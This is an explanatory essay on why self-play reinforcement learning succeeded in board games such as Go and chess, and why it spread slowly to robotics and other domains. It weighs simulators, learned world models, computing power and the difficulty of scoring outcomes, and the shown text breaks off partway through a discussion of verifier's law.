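# Why self-play succeeded in games and spread slowly elsewhere: algorithms, computing power or simulation

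## What self-play is and why it worked in games

Self-play trains a computer program by using copies or earlier versions of itself as opponents, partners or task-setters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes two early examples. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that improved partly by playing against itself, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached expert level in a similar way in the 1990s. Self-play became famous between 2016 and 2018, when the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind used it to build programs that beat the best human Go players and then the best existing programs at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind and others hoped to apply the method to problems such as designing superconductors and drug molecules. For years, however, it produced few comparable successes outside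 games, and researchers have disagreed about why.

### The basic terms

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The system observes a situation, acts, receives a reward (often zero until the end) and then faces a new situation. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the aim as maximizing the expected total reward over time, with a discount that can make later rewards count for less.

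A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula whose numerical settings, called parameters, change a little with every round of training. A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given situation, such as White's chance of winning from a certain chess position. A simulator is a program that computes what happens after an action, so the system can practice without real trials. For a board game, a short program that applies the rules is a complete simulator.

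Go and chess are also zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Game theorists describe good play in such games by an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that keeps learning to beat its latest self can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting stronger. Zhang and colleagues call games with such cycles non-transitive, and they list convergence to poor strategies and heavy use of computation among the known limits of self-play.

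### The AlphaZero loop

Chess programs have long paired a search through future moves with a function that evaluates the positions reached. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades people wrote the evaluation function by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned its evaluation function, starting from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero stopped using human games in 2017, and AlphaZero, published a few months later, applied nearly the same procedure to three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle that can be summarized in four steps.

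1. A neural network takes in the board position *s* and puts out two things: a probability *p* for each possible move, which is the policy, and a number *v* between a loss (−1) and a win (+1), which is the value function. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless.
2. Before each move the program runs a tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before acting. AlphaZero's form is Monte Carlo tree search. It consists of 800 short excursions per move during training, each of which starts at the current position and goes down one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into its record of every move along the line.
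3. The program picks a move in proportion to how often the search visited it, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts and its value estimate comes closer to the actual result. The adjusted network plays the next games.

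The choice of line in the second step matters because the whole tree is too large to search. At each position, the search follows the move *a* with the highest sum Q(*s*,*a*) + U(*s*,*a*). Q is the average value found so far beneath that move. U is a bonus proportional to P(*s*,*a*)/(1 + N(*s*,*a*)), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits to it. The search therefore explores moves the network rates highly early on, but the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, and the choice comes to depend on the average value.

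The fourth step minimises a single quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities *p* match the search's probabilities π. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large, which guards against fitting the training games too closely.

The network learns both from the search, which finds better moves than the network would choose unaided, and from the result of each finished game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much the search contributes in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero. The trained network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, and 5,185 when it used search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Each round of training builds some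 of the search's advantage into the network, so the next search starts from better first guesses. DeepMind (2017) explained when it announced the program that each round improves the player slightly, which also improves the games it learns from next.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt a Go program during a sabbatical, explains in Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang* (2026) why this is such an efficient way to learn. In most reinforcement learning, it is hard to work out which of many actions caused the final result, a problem called credit assignment. If a player wins after 150 moves, some of those moves were probably bad, but the player can't tell which from the win alone. AlphaZero's search largely avoids this problem by recommending a move at every position, in lost games as well as won ones.

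Jang adds that the search does not always improve on the network, because it is only as good as the value estimates at the ends of its lines. If a program often resigns early, for example, its training data may contain too few finished endgames, which can make its value estimates for late positions worse and spread the errors backwards through the search. One remedy is to forbid resignation in a tenth of the games. The training loop needs a steady supply of results determined by the rules rather than by the network's own estimates. Early in training, almost all the improvement comes from those results. The network learns to tell who is winning near the end of the game, then earlier, and only then can the search help much in choosing moves.

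AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-taught player became stronger than it within 24 hours. The team saw none of the oscillation that earlier research had led people to fear, so any cycles that exist in Go did not stop progress.

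AlphaZero trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go, using thousands of specialised chips, according to its peer-reviewed account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million. The same network design and nearly the same settings served all three games, although they suit chess less well than Go because chess pieces can cross the whole board in one move and pawns go only forward. The algorithm could therefore move between board games without redesign, but the results left open whether it would work elsewhere, since all three games have two players who take turns and can see the whole position.

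### What a board game supplies free of charge

AlphaZero's makers stressed that it had no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. That is true, but the rules turn out to be a generous gift. Silver and colleagues list exactly what the program received, and the central item is perfect knowledge of the rules, which the program used for three purposes: to compute the positions that follow from a sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game, and to score it. (The other items are minor, such as a network layout that matches the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum length after which a chess game counts as drawn.)

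First, a game provides an exact simulator. If a program searches thirty moves ahead, the position it reaches is exactly the one those moves would produce on a real board. With an approximate simulator, that position could be wrong, because an error at one step carries into the next.

The rules also produce an unambiguous final score, though Go needed a small adjustment for this. Human players stop when both agree that the game is over, often long before the board is full, and use their judgement to agree on the score. Computer programs use a variant called Tromp-Taylor scoring, which lets a simple algorithm count any final board, as Jang explained to Dwarkesh, but requires programs to play through endings that humans would skip. Few practical activities can be scored unambiguously after such a small change.

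Self-play also gives a program an opponent that is always about as strong as it is, because the opponent is a copy. Small improvements therefore show up as wins, whereas a beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and learns almost nothing about which ideas were better than others. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that whatever a program discovers, its opponent immediately uses against it. As the program improves, it faces opponents at every level from hopeless to superhuman, without anyone having to find or build them.

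Finally, a computer can play a huge number of games quickly. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in its 9 hours of training, or roughly 1,350 every second. Simulated games wear out no equipment, injure nobody and restart instantly. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, told VentureBeat in January 2022 that games offer a theoretically infinite amount of training data, and Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence pointed to the speed of their simulation. Bryan Catanzaro of the chip maker Nvidia added that games have clear rules and objectives that the real world lacks.

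Games provide these advantages together, and the simulator and the score come from the same few lines of rules. This helps anyone building a Go program, but it makes it hard to tell which advantage mattered most, because success at Go would look the same whichever it was.

### The debate of early 2018

The main competing explanations appeared in print within about two months of the first AlphaZero paper. In February 2018, Quanta Magazine asked several researchers how widely the method could be applied, and they disagreed about what the obstacle was.

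Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, and pointed to the difficulty of specifying a goal. In chess the goal is easy to express as a number. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly while obeying the law and giving due weight to human life in uncertain situations, which is difficult to turn into a reward. His example of a badly chosen goal was Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that was meant to engage people but began posting racist insults and went offline in less than a day. Tay is a weak example, since users deliberately fed it abuse, but the argument does not depend on it, because a system that practises against a flawed score for millions of rounds will learn to exploit the flaw.

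Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms, saw simulation as the obstacle. She said all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulated physics is good enough to get a robot arm started, but it misses the details of touching surfaces, so even screwing a cap onto a bottle takes practice with a real arm and a real bottle. Policies trained in a simulator therefore perform worse in the physical world, and engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. A possible alternative is a world model, a simulator that is itself learned from data, but Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal warned that a learned, estimated model is hugely different from a true one, especially where reality is complex.

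Sutskever was more hopeful because specialised hardware was becoming faster and easier to get, which he thought would give engineers a reason to pose more problems as games. He expected self-play and other methods that use very large amounts of computation to become steadily more important, and he suggested that dialogue systems might train by talking to themselves. On this view, the method was already sound and would spread beyond games as chips improved.

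David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto said the winning methods were "almost a blast from the past" with more computation behind them. His remark could suggest that old methods, having succeeded at Go once chips were fast enough, would succeed at other problems with faster chips still. It could also suggest that old methods had gone about as far as they could, and that other problems needed new ones. Josh Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology leaned toward the second view, seeing a huge gulf between the creative exploration of ideas and anything AI systems then did.

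One explanation from that debate, that hidden information and complexity limit self-play, is now much weaker. Noam Brown, who had helped build a champion poker program, complained that the field neglected hidden information, and the article described the video game StarCraft II, with its hidden armies and thousands of rapid moves, as still beyond AI. Within a few years, programs trained largely by self-play had reached the top level there too. Zhang and colleagues count poker and complex video games alongside Go among the settings where self-play produced strategies beyond human expertise. DeepMind's StarCraft program first learned from human matches and could not use AlphaZero's tree search, but hidden information and complexity evidently did not stop self-play where there was a fast simulator and a clear winner.

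### What needs explaining

Machine learning also advanced outside games, through methods other than self-play. Language models advanced through pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of human-made data, before any reinforcement learning. Protein-structure prediction looked like a candidate for self-play in 2018. Hundreds of thousands of people had already played Foldit, an online game that awards points for stable and plausible protein shapes, and Quanta Magazine suggested that a program might train similarly by trying to beat its own best score. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that later transformed the field, instead learned mainly from structures that biologists had already determined by experiment.

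In self-play, a system generates its own practice, its results are scored automatically, and the improved system generates harder practice. The narrower puzzle is why this method produced spectacular results in games but was slow to produce comparable ones elsewhere, during years when other methods did well.

Even this narrower statement depends on the domain and the date. As of late 2026, progress in mathematics and programming is fast, partly because of reinforcement learning. Developers have a pretrained language model attempt a problem many times and reinforce the attempts that pass a verifier, an automatic procedure that checks whether a result is right, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Dwarkesh Patel told Jang he was stunned that a model could learn to build complicated software from only a yes or a no. Like AlphaZero, this approach uses automatic scoring and easily repeated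 attempts. But it starts from a pretrained model rather than from scratch, and its basic form has no opponent or tree search, so whether it is a late application of AlphaZero's method or a different method is open to dispute. Progress on physical tasks has been slower. Jang, who until recently led AI at the robot maker 1X, told Patel that teams training large robot models still concentrate on getting a desired capability to appear at all.

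The explanations are easier to compare if we imagine changing one input at a time. We can ask whether self-play would have spread faster beyond games if researchers in 2018 had had only better algorithms, only more computing power or only better simulators, with everything else unchanged.

| What was missing | The single gift | What should have followed |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful simulator | A program that computes friction, weather and other people's behaviour as exactly as the rules of Go compute a capture | Robots and vehicles improve as AlphaZero did, with the chips, algorithms and rewards of 2018 |
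| A reliable score | An automatic judge of whether a proof, a program or a drive was good | Self-play spreads wherever the judge works, even with simulators and methods unchanged |
| Better algorithms | A way to find better actions and assign credit where AlphaZero's search does not fit | Existing simulators, scores and chips suddenly yield much more |
| Computing power | Many times more chips of the same kind | The methods of 2018, run for longer, succeed outside games |

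Of algorithms, computing power and simulation, the binding constraint is the one that would bring the most further progress if it alone were increased. It can differ between domains. A programmer's test suite serves as both a fast simulator and a rough score, while a robot folding laundry may have neither. The constraint can also change over time, since relieving one shortage tends to expose the next.

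The inputs can also partly substitute for one another, which makes it harder to say what would have happened without one of them. According to Jang, KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, needed about a fortieth of the computing power that earlier strong programs had used to learn from scratch, so a better method can replace many chips. Other inputs are useless without each other. An exact simulator of a business negotiation would let a program practice millions of deals, but the program would learn nothing from them without some measure of a good deal.

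## The view that a simulator is missing

Self-play uses computing power to generate training experience. This works only where a program can compute the consequences of an action faster than they would occur in the real world. Researchers who see simulation as the missing input think few domains outside games meet this condition.

### Real time and computer time

Suppose a robot needs one minute to try a task, such as putting a plate in a rack, and needs ten million tries to learn it well. Ten robots sharing the work would make a million tries each, which would take about 694 days if they never stopped to recharge, broke down or waited for somebody to pick up a dropped plate.

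The table compares this with the figures that Silver and colleagues reported for AlphaZero in 2017. (Their Go run was shorter than the 13-day run in the peer-reviewed account.)

| Learner | Trials | Time | Trials per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours | about 1,360 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours | about 560 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 34 hours | about 170 |
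| Ten robots, one-minute task | 10 million tries | 694 days | about 0.17 |

The ten robots would need more than eight years to make as many tries as AlphaZero played games of chess in nine hours.

DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's games, and on average each chip finished a game of chess about every four seconds. A laboratory could double the number of games by doubling the number of chips. It could also buy more robots, and ten thousand of them would get through the ten million tries in about 17 hours. But robots are harder to add than chips, and a half-trained one can do damage. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) lists three difficulties with letting a half-trained policy practise on a physical robot: keeping it safe, resetting the scene, and supplying rewards in real time.

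Using more robots also wouldn't replace AlphaZero's search. Before each move in training, the program explored 800 possible continuations, returning each time to the current position. If an average game lasts 100 moves, the chess run involved about 3.5 trillion such continuations. A robot can't drop a cup 800 times to find the best grip and then return to the moment before the first drop. Without a simulator, the learner loses most of its practice and the move-by-move guidance from search that made AlphaZero's practice so informative.

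This view fits self-play's success at poker and StarCraft II, since a computer can run both games quickly. But a simulator is not enough by itself. Proof checkers, which compute the effect of each step in a formal proof exactly, existed long before AlphaZero, yet as of 2018 no program had become a superhuman mathematician by practising with one.

### What makes a domain hard to simulate

A conventional robot simulator advances in small time steps. At each step it determines which objects are touching, computes the forces that keep them from passing through one another, and updates their positions and speeds. A ball in flight is easy to simulate this way, but contact is much harder because a tiny difference can change the outcome. For example, a finger that arrives two millimetres too far to the left may push a cup over instead of gripping it.

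Errors in simulated friction can also make a policy fail in the real world. A common approximation is that a surface can resist sliding with a force of up to μ times the force pressing on it, where μ depends on the two materials. A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons, so two fingers can hold it if 2μN is at least 2.9, where N is the force in newtons with which each finger presses. Each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, and at least 3.7 if μ is 0.4. A policy that learned to press with 3 newtons in a simulator where μ is 0.5 will therefore drop real cups whose μ is 0.4. Real friction also changes with dust, moisture and wear, so measuring it once is not enough.

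Rare events are difficult for another reason. Engineers build into a simulator only the situations they think of, and few would think of a bird flying straight at a car's camera, an example Quanta Magazine gave in 2018. A simulator learned from recordings can also miss rare events. If something happens on average once in 10,000 hours of driving, it has only about a 22% chance of appearing in 2,500 hours of recordings, and a single appearance is very little to learn from.

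Other people are perhaps the hardest thing to simulate. In a two-player zero-sum game, it matters little that a program's copy plays unlike a human, because an equilibrium strategy does at least as well on average against any opponent as against a copy of itself. Traffic is not zero-sum, so cars that practised only with copies of themselves might settle on a smooth way of merging that no human driver follows, and would then do worse on real roads than in simulation. A useful driving simulator must reproduce how people react, including to the car being trained.

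Errors in modelling other agents also add to errors in modelling the physical surroundings. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) compared two ways of simulating sequences that involve another agent. Sequences longer than about 15 steps were more accurate when they began with the other agent's actual policy and switched to a learned model of it later, because early mistakes about the agent had no chance to grow. But the opposite order gave more useful training data, so a simulator may need more than accuracy.

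### Why training finds a simulator's mistakes

An engineer who tests a finished design in a slightly inaccurate simulator gets a slightly inaccurate answer, but training in the same simulator can produce a much worse result. Training uses the simulator to choose between policies, so it favours policies that score too well because of the simulator's errors.

A policy's simulated score is Ĵ(π) = J(π) + ε(π), where J is the score it would earn in reality and ε is the simulator's error for that policy. Training can raise Ĵ by increasing either J or ε, and the simulator alone cannot distinguish the two. If 1,000 policies are equally good in reality and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the policy with the highest simulated score will have an error about 3.2 standard deviations above zero on average, or about 4.9 with a million policies. So a simulator that is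 right on average still overrates the policy that training picks, and searching more policies makes this worse.

Real training does more than pick from a random batch. Every update changes the parameters in whatever direction raises the simulated score, which can carry the policy into situations that the simulator's builders never checked. A simulator might, for example, let a robot's foot sink slightly into the floor during one time step and then push it out too hard in the next. People may not notice while the robot walks normally. But if the robot stamps in the right rhythm, it gains energy from this error, travels further and earns more reward, so training reinforces the stamping. After a million rounds, the robot may be vibrating across the floor in a way that no physical machine could copy. Rewarding distance travelled is sensible in this example, and only the physics is wrong.

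Self-play could make this worse. If both players can use the flaw, each will also learn to defend against it, and more and more of the training will concern a game that exists only in the simulator. In 2026, TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* raised the basic worry about the newest learned simulators, which is that a system that learns from inaccurate physics may get very good at solving problems that don't exist elsewhere.

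### MuZero and planning with a learned model

The main reply to this case is that a program can learn a simulator from data, so nobody has to write one by hand. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches without being given the rules. It replaces them with three learned functions that are trained together.

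1. A representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and puts out the next hidden state and the reward it predicts for that action.
3. A prediction function takes a hidden state and puts out a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

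The search works much as AlphaZero's does, except that it moves from one hidden state to the next through the dynamics function. For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game that it has actually played and feeds the dynamics function the next five actions from that game. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce

l = Σₖ (reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ) + c‖θ‖²

where *k* runs from the starting position to the fifth step. The value error compares MuZero's estimate with the final result in board games, and in video games with the rewards of the next few steps plus a later value estimate. The policy error compares its action probabilities with those of the search.

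This formula does not require the hidden state to look like a board. The model has to predict only what planning needs, which saves a great deal of effort. However, a hand-written chess simulator could train a program to lose as well as to win, while a model that has learned only what matters for winning may be useless for any other goal.

In Go, MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues also let it search for up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and found that the extra time improved play as much with the learned model as with the true rules. Averaging may be part of the reason. Silver and colleagues argued that AlphaZero's search averages many position estimates, so individual mistakes tend to cancel, whereas a traditional chess search picks the best line and can carry its largest mistake up to the final decision. The same averaging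 should make MuZero less vulnerable to an occasional bad prediction.

In 57 Atari video games, MuZero set a new record for average score, but extra search helped far less than in Go and stopped helping at about 100 excursions per move. The team suspected that the learned model was less accurate in Atari games than in Go. MuZero's dynamics function also predicts only one outcome for each action, and the team left games with random events or hidden information to later work.

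MuZero still needed a fast simulator. It planned inside its own model, but it gathered all its experience by playing the actual games, where the real rules determined the results. Its main Atari experiment used 20 billion frames of each game, which would take about ten and a half years to play at normal speed. Training took 12 hours because a computer can run Atari games much faster than a person can play them, but a robot's experience in the physical world can't be sped up this way.

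A version of MuZero designed to need less data repeatedly reran its search on stored play with the latest network to learn more from it. It used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was 731% on a scale where 100% matches human testers, compared with 2,041% for the full version. Better use of old experience can therefore replace a lot of new experience, though with lower performance.

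### Dreamer 4 and practice inside a learned game

Hafner and colleagues went further and trained a policy to get a diamond in the video game Minecraft without any practice in the game itself. Minecraft players dig, build and make tools in a world of blocks, and experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. The system, Dreamer 4, learns in three phases.

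Training begins with 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. One network compresses each frame of video, and another learns to predict the next compressed frame from the previous ones and the player's actions. Together they form the world model, which has two billion parameters. The team then extends the second network to imitate what the players did in each of 20 tasks and predict the reward for completing them. The rewards come from events already marked in the recordings.

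In the last phase, the policy trains inside the world model. Starting from a moment in a recording, the policy chooses actions and the model generates the frames that follow. The learned reward function scores the result, and a value function estimates the reward that would come after the generated frames end. Training reinforces actions that turn out better than expected and penalises the policy for moving too far from the version that imitates people. The penalty probably helps limit exploitation, since it keeps the policy close to situations that appear in the recordings.

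The team then tested the finished policy in real Minecraft, in 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting with no items in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond, the hardest goal, in only 0.7%. A policy that imitated people and started from Gemma 3, Google's pretrained vision and language model, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 was more successful and quicker after practicing in the world model than before, so skills learned there carried over to the actual game.

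The world model learned much of what it knew from video alone. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. Its predictions still gained 85% or 100% of the benefit of having every action, depending on the measure of picture quality. In another test, they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model still gained at least three-quarters of the benefit in two very different-looking parts of the game that it had seen only in video without actions. If this holds outside games, ordinary internet video could supply most of what a simulator needs.

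People who played inside the model completed 14 of 16 short tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested, but it is still far from a copy of Minecraft. Its predictions can use only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues also trained a version on recordings of robots and let people steer a robot arm inside it to pick up objects and flip over a bowl. They did not train a robot policy in it, so the successful transfer they showed was from a learned program to a hand-written one, Minecraft.

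Speed is a less obvious limit. On one graphics chip, Dreamer 4's world model produces 21 frames a second, while Minecraft runs at 20, so a single stream of play is hardly faster in the learned simulator than in the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, describes slower sampling as the trade-off for a model accurate enough to train in. Many chips can run many streams at once, but generating this experience takes far more computing power than a game of chess.

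### Genie and general-purpose world models

Dreamer 4 simulates one game in enough detail to train a policy in it. DeepMind built its Genie models to simulate almost any scene, and Google DeepMind (2024) trained Genie 2 on a large collection of videos. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced its successor, Genie 3, which generates a world from a typed description and lets the user move around in it at 24 frames a second. Genie 3 generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's latest action, without storing a three-dimensional map. It therefore uses those earlier frames to show the same tree when the user turns back to it, which it can do for about a minute. Its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes.

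DeepMind tested whether Genie 3 could be useful for training by connecting it to SIMA, an existing agent for three-dimensional games. SIMA pursued the goals it was given by sending movement commands, while Genie 3, which was not given the goals, generated the consequences. Because SIMA had learned elsewhere, this tested only compatibility and provides much weaker evidence than Dreamer 4's thousand episodes in the real game. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also acknowledge that agents can perform only a limited range of actions in Genie 3, and that accurately simulating interactions between several independent agents is an unsolved problem.

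Genie 4 followed in a research preview on 27 October 2026 and reached paying subscribers on 18 November. It adds sound and conversation, and users can change a scene with typed instructions while it runs. DeepMind says that collisions and human movement are more realistic. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* quotes DeepMind's aim of building training environments for robots and agents, and says that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), a Japanese report on the public launch, says that the official model page gives only about one minute of continuous use.

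DeepMind also showed an experiment in which another of its models divided a task into steps and Genie 4 generated video of a humanoid robot playing checkers. The experiment shows that Genie 4 can depict a robot at work convincingly, but not that a robot learned anything from the video. Mynavi News reports that complex physical interaction and long-term consistency remain research problems for Genie 4. Gripping a plate is a complex physical interaction, so the newest general-purpose model is still weak at simulating the same interactions that make hand-written robot simulators unreliable.

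A learned model can replace just part of a simulator. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (Xu, Heiden and colleagues, 2025) keeps a conventional robot simulator and replaces only the part that computes motion and contact forces. The learned part is specific to each robot but can work in different tasks and surroundings. Learned simulators can also adapt to measurements from real machines, so this approach could correct a wrong friction value without having to learn what the robot's surroundings look like.

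### How small errors grow

A learned simulator predicts each step from its own previous prediction. If it gets 99% of steps right, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance that a 100-step sequence is entirely right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is about 90%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all right | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
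| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the simulator run about ten times as long with the same reliability. The simulator would need to be right on about 99.997% of steps to have an even chance of simulating all 24,000 actions of a diamond hunt without an error.

This calculation is rough and can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Training rarely needs a perfect sequence, since a cloud in the wrong place does no harm. Some errors also shrink over time. A marble rolling around in a bowl ends up at the bottom even if the model has its starting position slightly wrong. Other errors grow, as in billiards, where a slight error in the angle of one collision becomes a larger error at the next. An error that grows by 5% at each step is more than 130 times as large after 100 steps. Mistakes may also not be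 independent, because once a model has generated a frame unlike anything in its training data, its next prediction is likely to be worse.

Hafner and colleagues limit the problem by slightly blurring the earlier frames that Dreamer 4 relies on, so that it learns to cope with imperfect input. They also have it predict each clean frame directly, because the usual method leaves subtle errors that build up over a long video. This change roughly halved a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video, from 124 to 57.

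Another way is to keep the imagined sequences short. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes the usual loop. The current policy acts in the real system for an episode, the program updates its model with the new observations, and the policy then practises in short imagined sequences that each start from a real situation. If the model predicts each step with 99% accuracy, a five-step sequence is entirely correct about 95% of the time, and any errors don't carry over to the next sequence.

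*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) tested how long these sequences should be. Its learned model stayed reasonably accurate for 200 steps, but policies learned better from shorter sequences, and 500-step sequences were too inaccurate to be useful. Even sequences of a single step gave results that were surprisingly hard to beat. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, policies that scored well in the model also scored well in the environment, so they had apparently not learned to exploit the model's errors. However, Hopper is itself a computer simulation, and a physical robot would be a harder test.

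Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts*, used only single-step predictions, so the model's errors could not compound, and chose varied starting points to get more out of each prediction. In preliminary tests on simulated walking, their method learned as quickly as the best model-based methods with much less computation. But a one-step prediction can't show that a move will lead to trouble 50 steps later. The value function has to estimate those later effects, and it may also be wrong, so short sequences replace some of the model's errors with errors in the value function.

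Fresh real data corrects mistakes that shorter sequences can't. Suppose a policy is trained to stamp because stamping makes the simulated robot fly. When the real robot stamps and stays on the ground, training the model on that result removes the false advantage. Training tends to lead the policy to the model's weak points, so the new data comes from where the model most needs correcting. But every correction takes real time, and on a physical robot some may also break something.

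### Whether a missing simulator is a separate shortage

Dreamer 4 learned its simulator of Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings rather than from programmed rules, using at least 256 specialised chips and a training method that kept errors from building up too quickly. MuZero learned its model of Go through self-play and a new algorithm. If data, computing power and algorithms can produce a simulator, the lack of one is not a fully separate explanation for self-play's slow spread. In the thought experiment where researchers in 2018 receive a perfect simulator and nothing else, they would also be receiving everything needed to build it.

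In some domains, the lack of a simulator is almost entirely a lack of computing power or algorithms. Scientists know the equations for the flow of air and water, but solving them in detail can take far longer than the flow itself. An accurate program that runs slower than the world is no use for self-play, so faster chips would directly help. Where recordings are plentiful but learned models lose consistency within minutes, as Genie's worlds do, the shortage is at least partly one of algorithms.

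The reduction is less convincing where the necessary data does not yet exist. Recordings show the results of actions that people took, but a policy improves by trying other actions. Minecraft players try almost everything, while surgeons and drivers avoid actions that could hurt people. Video also leaves out some of the most important facts, such as how hard a hand grips a cup. If several different forces would look the same on video and nobody measured the real one, more computing power cannot recover it.

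Someone then has to collect the missing observations by acting in the world in real time, so the calculation for the ten robots also applies to collecting data for the simulator. Reusing a simulator learned for one task in others can still reduce some of this work. If a laboratory spent 694 days finding out how plates, cups and cutlery respond to a robot's grip, it would not have to repeat that work for each new way of loading a dishwasher.

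## The view that a reliable score is missing

In self-play, a game engine computes the position that follows each move and determines who has won. A better simulator improves only the first of these. Self-play also requires a reliable way to judge which outcomes are good, and some researchers think most domains outside games lack one.

### Simulating and scoring

Simulating essay writing requires no model of physics. The state after each word is the text so far, so a computer can produce thousands of drafts with little computing power. Two copies of a program could compete to write the better essay, but no rule determines the winner, and experienced editors often disagree about which essay is better.

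Engineers can simulate a bridge well enough to predict how it will bend under traffic and wind. But they judge a design by its cost, safety, lifespan and appearance, and a change that improves one of these often worsens another. To combine them into a single reward, somebody has to decide, for example, how much money an extra decade of use is worth. A robot loading a dishwasher is easy to score, because anyone can see whether the plate is in the rack, but hard to simulate, because simulators model contact between objects poorly.

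| Task | Computing what happens next | Scoring the result |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Exact and fast | Exact and fast |
| Writing an essay | Trivial | No agreed standard |
| Designing a bridge | Good, though fine detail is slow | Several conflicting aims |
| Putting a plate in a rack | Unreliable where objects touch | Easy once the robot has tried |

A precisely defined task can also be hard to score. A discussion under the LessWrong post *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* gives the example of counting the solutions to a certain kind of logic problem. Nobody knows a quick way to confirm the total, but a slow program could find it by trying every combination. Choosing the fridge that best serves a buyer's long-term values is different, because nobody has stated exactly what the right answer would be. Domingos's doubts about giving a self-driving car a goal concerned this second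 kind of difficulty.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the best-known statement of this view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. However, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it.

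Wei's law is that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and he lists five conditions that make training easier:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
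4. The verdict closely follows the solution's real quality.
5. The score ranks solutions by quality, instead of only dividing them into right and wrong.

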